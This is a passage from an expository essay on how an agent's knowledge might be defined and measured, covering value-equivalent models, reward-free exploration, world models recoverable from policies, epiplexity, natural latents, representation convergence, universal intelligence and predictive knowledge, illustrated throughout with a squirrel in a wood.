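An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 probabilities that can vary freely. Requiring a model to be useful for four policies and five functions leaves at most 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 free dimensions. Requiring it for four policies and ten functions leaves none, so a model that is useful for enough purposes must match the environment exactly.

The purposes have to vary, though. In a later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) kept a single reward and required only that the model correctly predict how much reward each policy would collect. Even when the requirement covered every possible policy, many false models usually met it, and an agent that planned with any of them would still find a policy that was optimal in the real environment. Such a model can be wrong in any way about features that never affect the reward, such as the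 background of an image. For example, if mushrooms make no difference to a squirrel's hunger, its model could predict that they double in number every night, and the squirrel would eat just as well.

When an agent has limited capacity, a model tailored in this way can be better than one designed to be accurate in general. In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict every change of state as accurately as possible. They used a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object, and a pole balanced on a moving cart, and they limited how complex the models could be. Planning with the value-equivalent models led to better results, especially when the limits were tight. A model trained to predict everything may use its capacity on details that the planner never needs.

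### Exploring before anyone names a reward

An agent can also prepare for tasks it has not yet been given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. The agent first explores its environment without any reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen to be difficult, and has to find a good policy using only its records.

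Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent pretends that it will get a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and practises getting there.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the policies it has learned, follows it, and records the results.
3. From the records it estimates the probability of each result of each action.
4. When a real reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates.

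So the agent does use rewards while it explores, but they are all its own, and together they cover the whole environment.

Being ready for any reward takes more data than learning for one. Suppose there are S states and A actions, each attempt lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is at most 1. The agent's policy should fall short of the best possible total by no more than ε. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the number of attempts is about

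- SAH²/ε² when the agent knows the reward in advance
- S²AH²/ε² at the very least when it does not.

Suppose a squirrel in a wood with 100 places can choose among 4 actions at each of 10 steps. If it accepted a shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, it would need about 100 × 4 × 10² = 40,000 attempts to prepare for a known reward, and at least about 4 million to prepare for any reward.

The extra factor of S arises because the agent has to learn more about each action. For a known reward, it mainly needs the average value of the action's results, such as the 6 for shaking the branch. It can estimate that average about as quickly whether three different things might fall or a hundred. To be ready for any reward, it needs to know the probabilities of all the possible results accurately enough to calculate the average for every reward, and this takes roughly S times as much data.

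The first algorithm needed far more than the minimum, but later ones came closer. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, compared them after rescaling rewards so that the total is at most 1. A shortfall of 1 out of 10 then becomes ε = 0.1. The table gives the terms that matter most when ε is very small:

| Algorithm | Attempts | In the wood with 100 places |
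|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | 4 billion |
| RF-UCRL | S²AH²/ε² | 400 million |
| RF-Express | S²AH/ε² | 40 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | S²A/ε² | 4 million |

At ε = 0.1, another term in the first bound is even larger. The last bound matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors, but part of the improvement comes from Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an action's results do not depend on the time step, which makes the problem easier. The earlier algorithms allow for this dependence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Steier (2025), gives SAH³/ε² as the experience needed in environments with this dependence when the reward is known. The survey describes the extra factor of S as additional experience that the agent gathers up front and can use for many later tasks.

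Preparing for a long list of tasks takes much less exploration than preparing for every possible task. Zhang and colleagues cite an algorithm that prepares for N rewards, and its bound has the logarithm of N in place of the extra factor of S in the bounds above. In the squirrel's wood, this factor is about 7 for a thousand rewards, compared with 100 for every possible reward. It would reach 100 only with more than 10⁴³ rewards.

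A real wood has far more than 100 states, so a factor of S could make reward-free exploration impractical. Other researchers have found bounds on the data needed that do not grow with the number of states when a limited number of features can predict the results of actions. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved similar bounds for a broader class of environments, where actions have similar results in similar situations. These methods need less data because they start with a correct assumption about the environment.

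Even an agent that is ready for any reward does not need to know everything. If rewards are at most 1 per step and the best route to a hollow tree succeeds only once in a million attempts, the agent can ignore what happens inside the tree, because the tree adds almost nothing to its expected reward. If the reward for reaching the hollow were a billion, what happens inside could matter a great deal. "Any reward" therefore means any reward within a range that somebody has chosen.

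### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

An agent that explores in this way has accurate information because its designers made it collect some. Another agent might do well at many tasks through good habits alone, without containing anything that deserves to be called a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

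Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, someone who can see only its policy can work out how its environment responds to actions. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was an earlier attempt at such a result. It supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well is a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's actions are not random, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing.

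In their theorem, a goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of things in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's regret.

Suppose we want to find out how likely a squirrel is to turn up a nut when it digs under the oak, and that the chance is the same each time. We offer it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

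- turn left first, then dig under the oak ten times and find a nut *at most* r times
- turn right first, then dig under the oak ten times and find a nut *more than* r times.

The squirrel's first turn reveals which way it has chosen. If the true chance of a nut is 0.3, the two ways succeed with these probabilities:

| r | At most r nuts | More than r nuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
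| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As we raise r, a squirrel with no regret turns right up to r = 2 and left from r = 3 onwards. Since it switches at 3 out of 10, we can infer that the chance of a nut is about 0.3. A squirrel with a regret of 0.5 could turn either way when r is 2 or 3, because each direction is then at least half as good as the best one. But it still has to turn right at 1 and left at 4, so it first turns left at 2, 3 or 4, and we can estimate that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.4.

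By repeating this for every action and result, we can recover a whole world model. If p is the true probability of a result, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and at most 0.01 when n is 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information if its goals are long enough. The bound is weaker for rare events. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the error could be about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about how rare the event is.

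The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret for every goal the method uses. Real agents may not manage this, so Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

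Short-sighted agents are an exception. If a squirrel's goals all have to be met by its next action, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will dig for a nut whether digging succeeds 90% of the time or 10%, as long as every other action is less likely to work. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at all such immediate goals, but not at any that take longer, its policy need not contain any information about how large the probabilities are.

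The method is in some ways better evidence of knowledge than a probe, since it finds only information that affects what the agent does. It would help the owner of Flint's vacuum cleaner less, because the theorem doesn't cover machines that fail on purpose. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes the model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A squirrel could have a consistent habit for every goal we might give it and still be unable to answer a direct question about the oak.

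*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One was that the agent never acts at random. The new proof allows random choices if δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, a squirrel could choose with equal probability every time we offered it two ways to succeed, and we would learn nothing from its choices.

The other assumption was that the agent can always see what state the environment is in, but the result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. A blind squirrel with unlimited time could wander at random until it had dug under the oak ten times, without ever realising it had been there. It only has to get its first turn right, and for that it needs to know how likely a nut is. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the environment's real states. If the goals were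 about what the agent observes, a blind agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the wood.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. "Exactly three nuts in ten digs" covers 120 different sequences of hits and misses, but we can offer the squirrel a choice between just two sequences, such as finding a nut on its first dig or none in its first four. If the chance of a nut is 0.3, a squirrel with no regret prefers a hit on the first dig (0.3) to four misses in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.24), but prefers three misses in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) to a hit on the first dig. From these two choices, we can infer that the chance is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

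### If every task counts, so does every truth

These theorems remove the need to name a particular task, but they also defeat most of the purpose of relevance, which was to leave out facts the agent doesn't need. A squirrel that is ready for every task has to know how many mushrooms are on the stump. A model that is value equivalent for every function must encode accurate information about the mushrooms, and so must a policy with low regret for every goal that mentions them.

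Counting information as relevant if it is useful for any task excludes only noise and repetition. A stored list of coin tosses unconnected to the environment helps with no task in it, and a second copy of the temperature bit adds nothing to the first. "Useful for some task" then means little more than "informative about the environment", which mutual information already measured without naming a task. The definition therefore still includes the mushroom count, which relevance was added to exclude.

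An agent with limited memory still has to choose what to store. If it has room for one bit, Blackwell's theorem does not determine whether that bit should record the temperature or the wetness. The experiments with limited models suggest that it should store whatever suits the tasks it will face. Its reward, evolutionary history or designer has to determine which tasks those are.

A defender could choose a set of tasks between one and all, such as everything a squirrel might plausibly need to do in its lifetime. This is a reasonable way to build an agent, since preparing for a long list of tasks takes little more effort than preparing for one. But as a definition it has the same problem as Poole and Mackworth's domains, because someone would have to decide what goes on the list.

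Even "every task" depends on an earlier choice of which states of the world to list. Blackwell begins with a fixed list of possible states, and a task can reward only differences between them. The weather example has four states, none of which includes wind, so an agent with two bits knows everything the list distinguishes. If we add wind, there are eight states, and the same agent doesn't know whether it is windy. Whoever writes the list therefore decides what is relevant before anyone names a task, and can exclude the mushrooms by leaving them out.

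These approaches also keep the environment fixed. In a climate where temperature and wetness always went together, Blackwell's ordering would rank the temperature bit and the wetness bit as equals. The true model in value equivalence and the records from reward-free exploration each describe a single environment, and Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities they recover never change. A squirrel might therefore be ready for every task in its own wood but unprepared for any task in the next one.

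Coping with a changed environment can also require a different kind of knowledge. Suppose the leaves and the soil in a wood always get wet together. To do well at every task there, a squirrel needs to know only that they get wet together. If someone covered the soil, the squirrel would also need to know whether wet soil makes the leaves wet or the leaves drip onto the soil. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt to such changes, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new tasks.

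## Can knowledge be measured with no task, or with no environment?

If information counts as relevant whenever it helps with any task, the squirrel's mushroom count becomes relevant again. Another approach leaves out tasks and measures how much of an agent's information consists of patterns rather than isolated details. Other proposals keep tasks but average over every possible environment.

### Why noise scores highest

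The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it and stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is likely to be much shorter than the list itself.

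There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but at most 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are 10 or more bits shorter, so at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by that much.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on a task, but it does need a programming language, which mathematicians call a *reference machine*. Changing the machine changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator lets one machine run the other's programs.

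As a measure of knowledge, however, it ranks an agent that has memorised coin tosses above one that has learned physics. Flint raised this objection to using program length to tell the alien artefact from a rock.

*Sophistication* is meant to measure only the structured part of a string. It is the number of bits needed to describe the simplest set of strings that has the string as a typical member. The coin tosses are a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings, which has a short description, so their sophistication is low. The alternating string also has low sophistication, because the set containing only that string is easy to describe. Only strings with complicated patterns have high sophistication.

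*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's rules out proving that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit. The limit is typically a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes. Sophistication also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could find a simple pattern behind an encrypted message that looks like noise to everyone else.

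### Structure for a reader with limited time

Finzi and colleagues therefore put a time limit on the reader. They consider only programs that can assign a probability to any possible set of data within a time T, and choose the program P with the lowest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's probabilities. Data to which the program assigns a higher probability take fewer bits to record. The length of the selected program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures structure. The second term for that program is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures randomness.

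Suppose each day in a wood is either wet or dry, and matches the previous day 90% of the time. A 50-bit program that treats each day as a fair coin toss needs 1 bit per day to record the weather. A 200-bit program that contains the 90% rule needs only about 0.47 bits per day.

| Length of record | Coin-toss program | Program with the 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 50 + 100 = 150 | 200 + 47 = 247 |
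| 10,000 days | 50 + 10,000 = 10,050 | 200 + 4,690 = 4,890 |

If these are the only two programs, the longer record has an epiplexity of 200 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 4,690 bits. The shorter record has an epiplexity of 50 bits, because 100 days of weather are too few for the rule to save more bits than it takes to state.

Epiplexity also gives sensible results for noise. The figures below are for a million bits, and "low" means no more than the length of a short program:

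| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | low | about 1,000,000 |
| Alternating 0s and 1s | low | low | low |
| Pseudorandom bits from a 256-bit seed | at most 256 plus a short program | low | about 1,000,000 |

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can tell from coin tosses. Someone with unlimited time could still find the simple process behind the string by trying every seed. Finzi and colleagues proved the result in the last row assuming that such generators exist.

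They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s that change step by step by a simple rule. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps. Rule 15 makes repeating patterns, which the models learned almost at once, so there was little structure or randomness to measure. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its data counted as entirely random. Rule 54 makes shapes that move and collide, and the models kept learning about them for as long as they had computing power. All three rules are equally short to state, but only rule 54 gives a learner with limited computing power much to learn.

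More computing power can even reduce the structure a model learns. Once a model had enough computing power to apply rule 54 step by step, it no longer needed to learn how the shapes behave, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

This helps with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program from Silver's team that learned chess by playing itself. The rules of chess and the training method are short programs, so AlphaZero's trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet it contains megabytes of information about strategy. That information counts as structure for a reader who cannot repeat all those games.

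### Measuring structure from training curves

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. While a network trains, they record how many bits it needs to encode each new batch of data, and subtract the number the finished network would need for the same batch. Suppose the network needs 10, 6, 5 and 4 bits for four batches as it trains, and the finished network needs 4 bits for each. The estimate is 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9 bits. With coin tosses the network never improves, so the estimate is zero.

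This is a rough method. A more rigorous one trains a second network on data the first one generates and counts the bits needed to describe that training. It usually takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives a smaller figure, but the two methods tended to rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that a network could be trained to increase directly.

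Finzi and colleagues then examined whether data with more structure prepare a network for new tasks. In one experiment, they trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, which anyone can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the game might have reached it. This second version had higher epiplexity. After some further training, the networks trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, and clearly better at judging which player was ahead.

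They also found more epiplexity in text than in chess games, and more in chess games than in small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was randomness, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it prepares a network for a wider range of tasks. In a third comparison, an existing method of choosing training text gave both higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, because the method favours text on which the network is improving fastest, which is close to what the estimate measures. The better results are more interesting, because the method was not designed to produce them.

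The chess experiment is the best evidence of the three, because the games were the same in both versions. But it is a single comparison, and the advantage appeared in only one of the two new tasks. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", so a network could learn a lot that is irrelevant to a particular task. If the mushrooms in a wood multiplied by a complicated rule, learning that rule could score higher on this measure than learning anything about nuts.

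Epiplexity also leaves out much of what a squirrel most needs to know. If many squirrels each keep a nut under one of eight trees, the best program for their daily records contains the rule that a nut stays where it is, and this rule counts as structure. The program cannot contain the location of any one squirrel's nut, because the location varies from record to record. Those 3 bits therefore count as randomness, even though the squirrel needs them to find its nut.

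Epiplexity doesn't require a task, but it still depends on a data source, the amount of data, a time limit and a reference machine. It also doesn't require what an agent learns to be true, so it would count the structure a network learns from forged weather records.

### Structure in an agent's state

Epiplexity describes data, whereas a definition of knowledge has to describe an agent. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, apply the idea to agents by measuring the mutual information between an agent's internal state W and a variable Z that specifies which environment it is in:

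I(W; Z)

They want to know how much an agent learns for the energy it uses, so they also define the information it acquires in one episode:

I(W_after; Z | W_before)

This is the number of bits about the environment that are in the new state but not in the old one. A squirrel that knows which half of the wood its nut is in has 1 bit. If it then finds out the exact tree, it acquires 2 more. The measure does not subtract what the agent forgets. A squirrel that learns where a second nut is but forgets where the first was still acquires 3 bits, although it knows no more than before.

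Neither formula contains a reward, and both, unlike epiplexity, can count the squirrel's knowledge of where its own nut is. But someone has to choose Z, and that choice determines whether the squirrel's mushroom count adds to its score. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that complex real-world domains may have no unique, objective choice, so they treat Z as part of the specification of a test. They suggest leaving out differences that could never affect what the agent observes. This prevents someone from padding Z with details the agent could never detect, but it doesn't exclude the mushroom count, because the squirrel can see the mushrooms.

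When Z is not available, they recommend estimating epiplexity instead. Researchers can then avoid choosing Z, but they lose the credit for particular facts.

### Concepts that any agent could translate

Perhaps nobody needs to choose what an agent should represent, because the world makes some representations better than others. A person and a machine studying a gas might both arrive at the concept of temperature, whatever they wanted to do with the gas. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a type of concept that is guaranteed to translate between agents.

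A *latent variable* is something an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose that in some years every oak in a wood produces a huge crop of acorns, and in other years hardly any. "Good year or bad year" could be a latent variable for a squirrel. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Redundancy*: each part of the world is enough to reveal it. The squirrel can tell whether it is a good year by looking at only the northern or only the southern half of the wood.
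- *Mediation*: once an agent knows it, one part of the world gives no further information about another. If the squirrel already knows it is a good year, the details of the northern oaks tell it nothing more about the southern ones.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. We can determine a gas's temperature from any sizeable region of it, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in a distant region.

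Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about both halves of the wood but explain them with different latent variables, and Alice's variable is the kind of year. Bob's variable must account for everything the two halves have in common, including the kind of year, so Alice's variable can always be worked out from Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. Bob could use a complete description of either the northern or the southern half as his latent variable, because either description accounts for everything the halves share. So Alice's variable is guaranteed to translate only if each half alone is enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

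The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 tosses would usually give the same answer, and seeing them would leave, on average, only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

Natural latents can exclude the mushrooms without reference to a task. The number of mushrooms on one stump in the northern half can't be worked out from the southern half, so it fails the redundancy condition, but so does the location of a squirrel's nut.

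The result also depends on how we divide up the world. If the two parts are the wood today and the wood tomorrow, the natural latent is whatever stays the same overnight. This includes the nut's location, but also the number of mushrooms if none grow or rot. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

Some situations have no exact natural latent. If 80% of hot days and 60% of cold days are dry, temperature and wetness are related, but we can't infer anything about the relationship with certainty from either one. Although the theorem allows redundancy and mediation to be approximate, it assumes that the agents' predictions about the parts are identical. It therefore shows which concepts agents could share once they agree about an environment, but not that they must use those concepts, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited capacity often will.

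### Do neural networks agree about the world?

Experiments also suggest that different learners come to represent things similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. They conjectured that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, we might define knowledge by comparing an agent's representations with the shared ones, without choosing a task.

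A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are *neighbours*. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they find its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then count how many of those ten captions belong to the ten neighbouring pictures. If the models were unrelated, about 1% of the neighbours would match.

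Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other measures of similarity are misleading. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which makes even unrelated networks look more alike on those measures. Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger network has more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and measured how much similarity remained when the pairs no longer belonged together.

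After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared. On one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. The networks' representations increasingly match in placing a squirrel closer to a chipmunk than to a whale, but not in how much closer they place it.

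Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues had earlier found that the trend did not continue in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that it did continue if the captions described the pictures well. With detailed captions, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a broad exam was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement was not significantly related to scores on mathematical problems.

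The agreement is also far from complete. With good captions, vision and language models shared a little over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that they are becoming more alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. In the theory behind the hypothesis, the ideal representation places two events according to how much more often they occur together than they would by chance:

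log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose a squirrel comes across oaks in 10% of places, acorns in 10%, and both in 8%. The formula gives log₂(0.08/(0.1 × 0.1)) = 3 bits. If a stream scattered the acorns evenly, the squirrel would find both in 1% of places, and the formula would give log₂(0.01/(0.1 × 0.1)) = 0 bits. So even a perfect Platonic representation would describe a particular environment.

What a network is trained to do may matter as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes from thousands of training runs that a network's training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about. The frog's signal has the same problem, since it could be about flies, food or anything small and dark. The paper also argues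 that a better version of the hypothesis may need to consider how networks use their representations in tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from models of pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, which are the ones an agent needs. The pictures and text also reflect people's choices about what to photograph and describe, so the networks may agree partly because they learned from the same choices. Networks that agree can all be wrong, as two forecasters would be if they had learned from the same faulty thermometer.

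### Treating every environment equally

All these measures describe information about a particular environment or data source. We could remove this dependence by averaging an agent's performance over all possible environments.

The simplest average gives every environment the same weight, but then learning is useless. Suppose each of three trees may or may not have a nut under it, so there are eight possible woods. A squirrel digs under the first tree and finds a nut. Four woods are still possible, and each of the other two trees has a nut under it in half of them. The squirrel has learned nothing about where to dig next, and the same would be true if it had found no nut.

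David Wolpert, who later helped define semantic information, and William Macready proved this in general with their *no-free-lunch theorem*. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that, by this theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Under that average, an agent's observations can never help it predict anything it has not observed. The agent could still record its observations, but general knowledge would be of no use to it.

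The theorem depends on this even treatment of the environments. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, every method performs equally well if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that if we rearrange what is under the trees in any wood in the set, the resulting wood is also in the set.

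Suppose exactly two neighbouring trees in a row of three have nuts. The possible woods are nut–nut–nothing and nothing–nut–nut. Rearranging the first could give nut–nothing–nut, which is not in the set, so the theorem does not apply. The squirrel should dig under the middle tree first, because there is always a nut there.

Few sets are closed under permutation. With three trees there are 255 possible sets of woods, and only 15 are closed. With ten trees the number of possible sets has 309 digits, and only 2,047 are closed. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form a closed set. Real environments have regularities that make learning worthwhile, but an average that reflects those regularities has to weight some environments more than others.

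### Giving simple environments more weight

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed choosing the weights by simplicity. They define an agent's intelligence as its average success over all computable environments, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy π as

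Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν^π, with, for example, w_ν = 2^(−K(ν))

The sum covers every computable environment ν. V_ν^π is the policy's expected reward in ν, scaled between 0 and 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. The weights form a *universal prior*, which gives every computable environment some initial probability. Each environment includes its own rewards, so the average covers tasks as well.

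Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach this measure's true score in the limit, which makes a practical test difficult to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, as a reason for these weights.

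Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence, but a definition of knowledge could use their average by counting information as relevant if it raises an agent's score. The squirrel's memory of its nuts would then add almost nothing to its score. If the shortest description of its wood takes a million bits, the wood has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). General habits such as exploring and remembering would raise the score, but hardly any of the squirrel's particular memories would. Adjusting the weights for everything the squirrel has observed would favour woods like its own, but the score would then depend on the squirrel's environment again, through its history.

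### The choice of machine

Changing the reference machine changes an environment's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but the environment's weight depends exponentially on that complexity. A difference of 10 bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose food is always on the left in one environment and always on the right in another. On one machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 5 bits long, so the environments have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Counting only these two environments, a squirrel that always goes left scores 1/8 and one that always goes right scores 1/32. On another machine, the program lengths could be swapped, which would swap the scores.

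Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can be disastrous even for AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that Hutter designed to get the best possible average. They constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. Most of the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but never rewards it again once it deviates.

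Suppose a squirrel has such a prior, and the chosen policy is to dig only under the oak. The squirrel expects a reward of 0.2 if it stays, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also assigns a probability of about 91% to starving forever if it leaves. Even if the rest of the wood were perfect in the remaining 9% of cases, the expected reward for leaving would be at most about 0.09, so the squirrel stays. It then never sees anything that could change its mind, because the normal wood and the deadly wood look exactly the same from under the oak.

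The result can be a very poor agent. Suppose AIXI gets a reward for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence, and its prior commits it to a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will keep getting a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half of them right. Leike and Hutter also proved that for some machines, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score.

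Leaving out the weights and asking only whether one policy is at least as good as another in every environment doesn't avoid the problem either. Blackwell's ordering also leaves some pairs unranked, but this comparison can't rank any two policies that ever behave differently, because some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse.

Prediction without action is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. An ideal predictor that uses a universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s, and changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so any errors caused by a bad prior show up. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may stay wrong about actions it never takes.

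We could look for a natural machine, one without strange built-in preferences. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who weighted each machine by how easily other machines could simulate it. He found that no stable set of weights exists. We could instead require that the machine be easy to translate to and from some standard one, but someone would still have to choose that standard.

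Making the agent explore more is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. The squirrel would then sometimes act as if the wood were normal, leave the oak, and find that nothing terrible happens.

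Leike and Hutter describe another method that eventually does as well on average as the best policy, whatever the machine. But the agent has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. A squirrel that had to test every belief this way, for example, might have to eat poisonous berries to learn which ones are poisonous. An agent could also meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where its actions make no difference and every policy is therefore as good as the best one.

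## Can knowledge be built from predictions that the agent checks itself?

An average over every environment depends on weights that someone has to choose. A simpler test is for an agent in a single environment to predict what it will observe and check whether it was right. A squirrel that expects a nut under the oak can dig to find out. Nobody has to supply the answer, and the result is the same whether the squirrel's task is to eat or to avoid hawks.

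*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) proposed extending this test to all of an agent's knowledge of the world. Ring (2021) puts the idea in its strongest form in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, which was mostly written by about 2013. Ring's *predictive knowledge hypothesis* is that all knowledge can be reduced to predictions about one's own actions and sensations. For example, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will probably feel my keys.

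### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts future reward. A *general value function* predicts the future total of any signal the agent can observe, such as the reading of a light sensor, if the agent behaves in a certain way:

v(s) = E[c_{t+1} + γ_{t+1} c_{t+2} + γ_{t+1} γ_{t+2} c_{t+3} + … | S_t = s, π]

*s* is the current state, *c* is the signal, and π is the policy the prediction assumes. As in planning, γ makes later signals count for less, but here it can depend on the state. Once γ reaches 0, later signals don't count toward the prediction.

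Suppose a squirrel predicts how strongly it will smell nuts as it walks toward the oak, with γ fixed at 0.5. If the smell's strength is 0, 2 and 4 at the next three steps and zero after that, the correct prediction is 0 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 4) = 2.

The squirrel could also predict how many steps away the oak is. The signal is then 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until the squirrel touches the oak and 0 when it does. From four steps away, the correct prediction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

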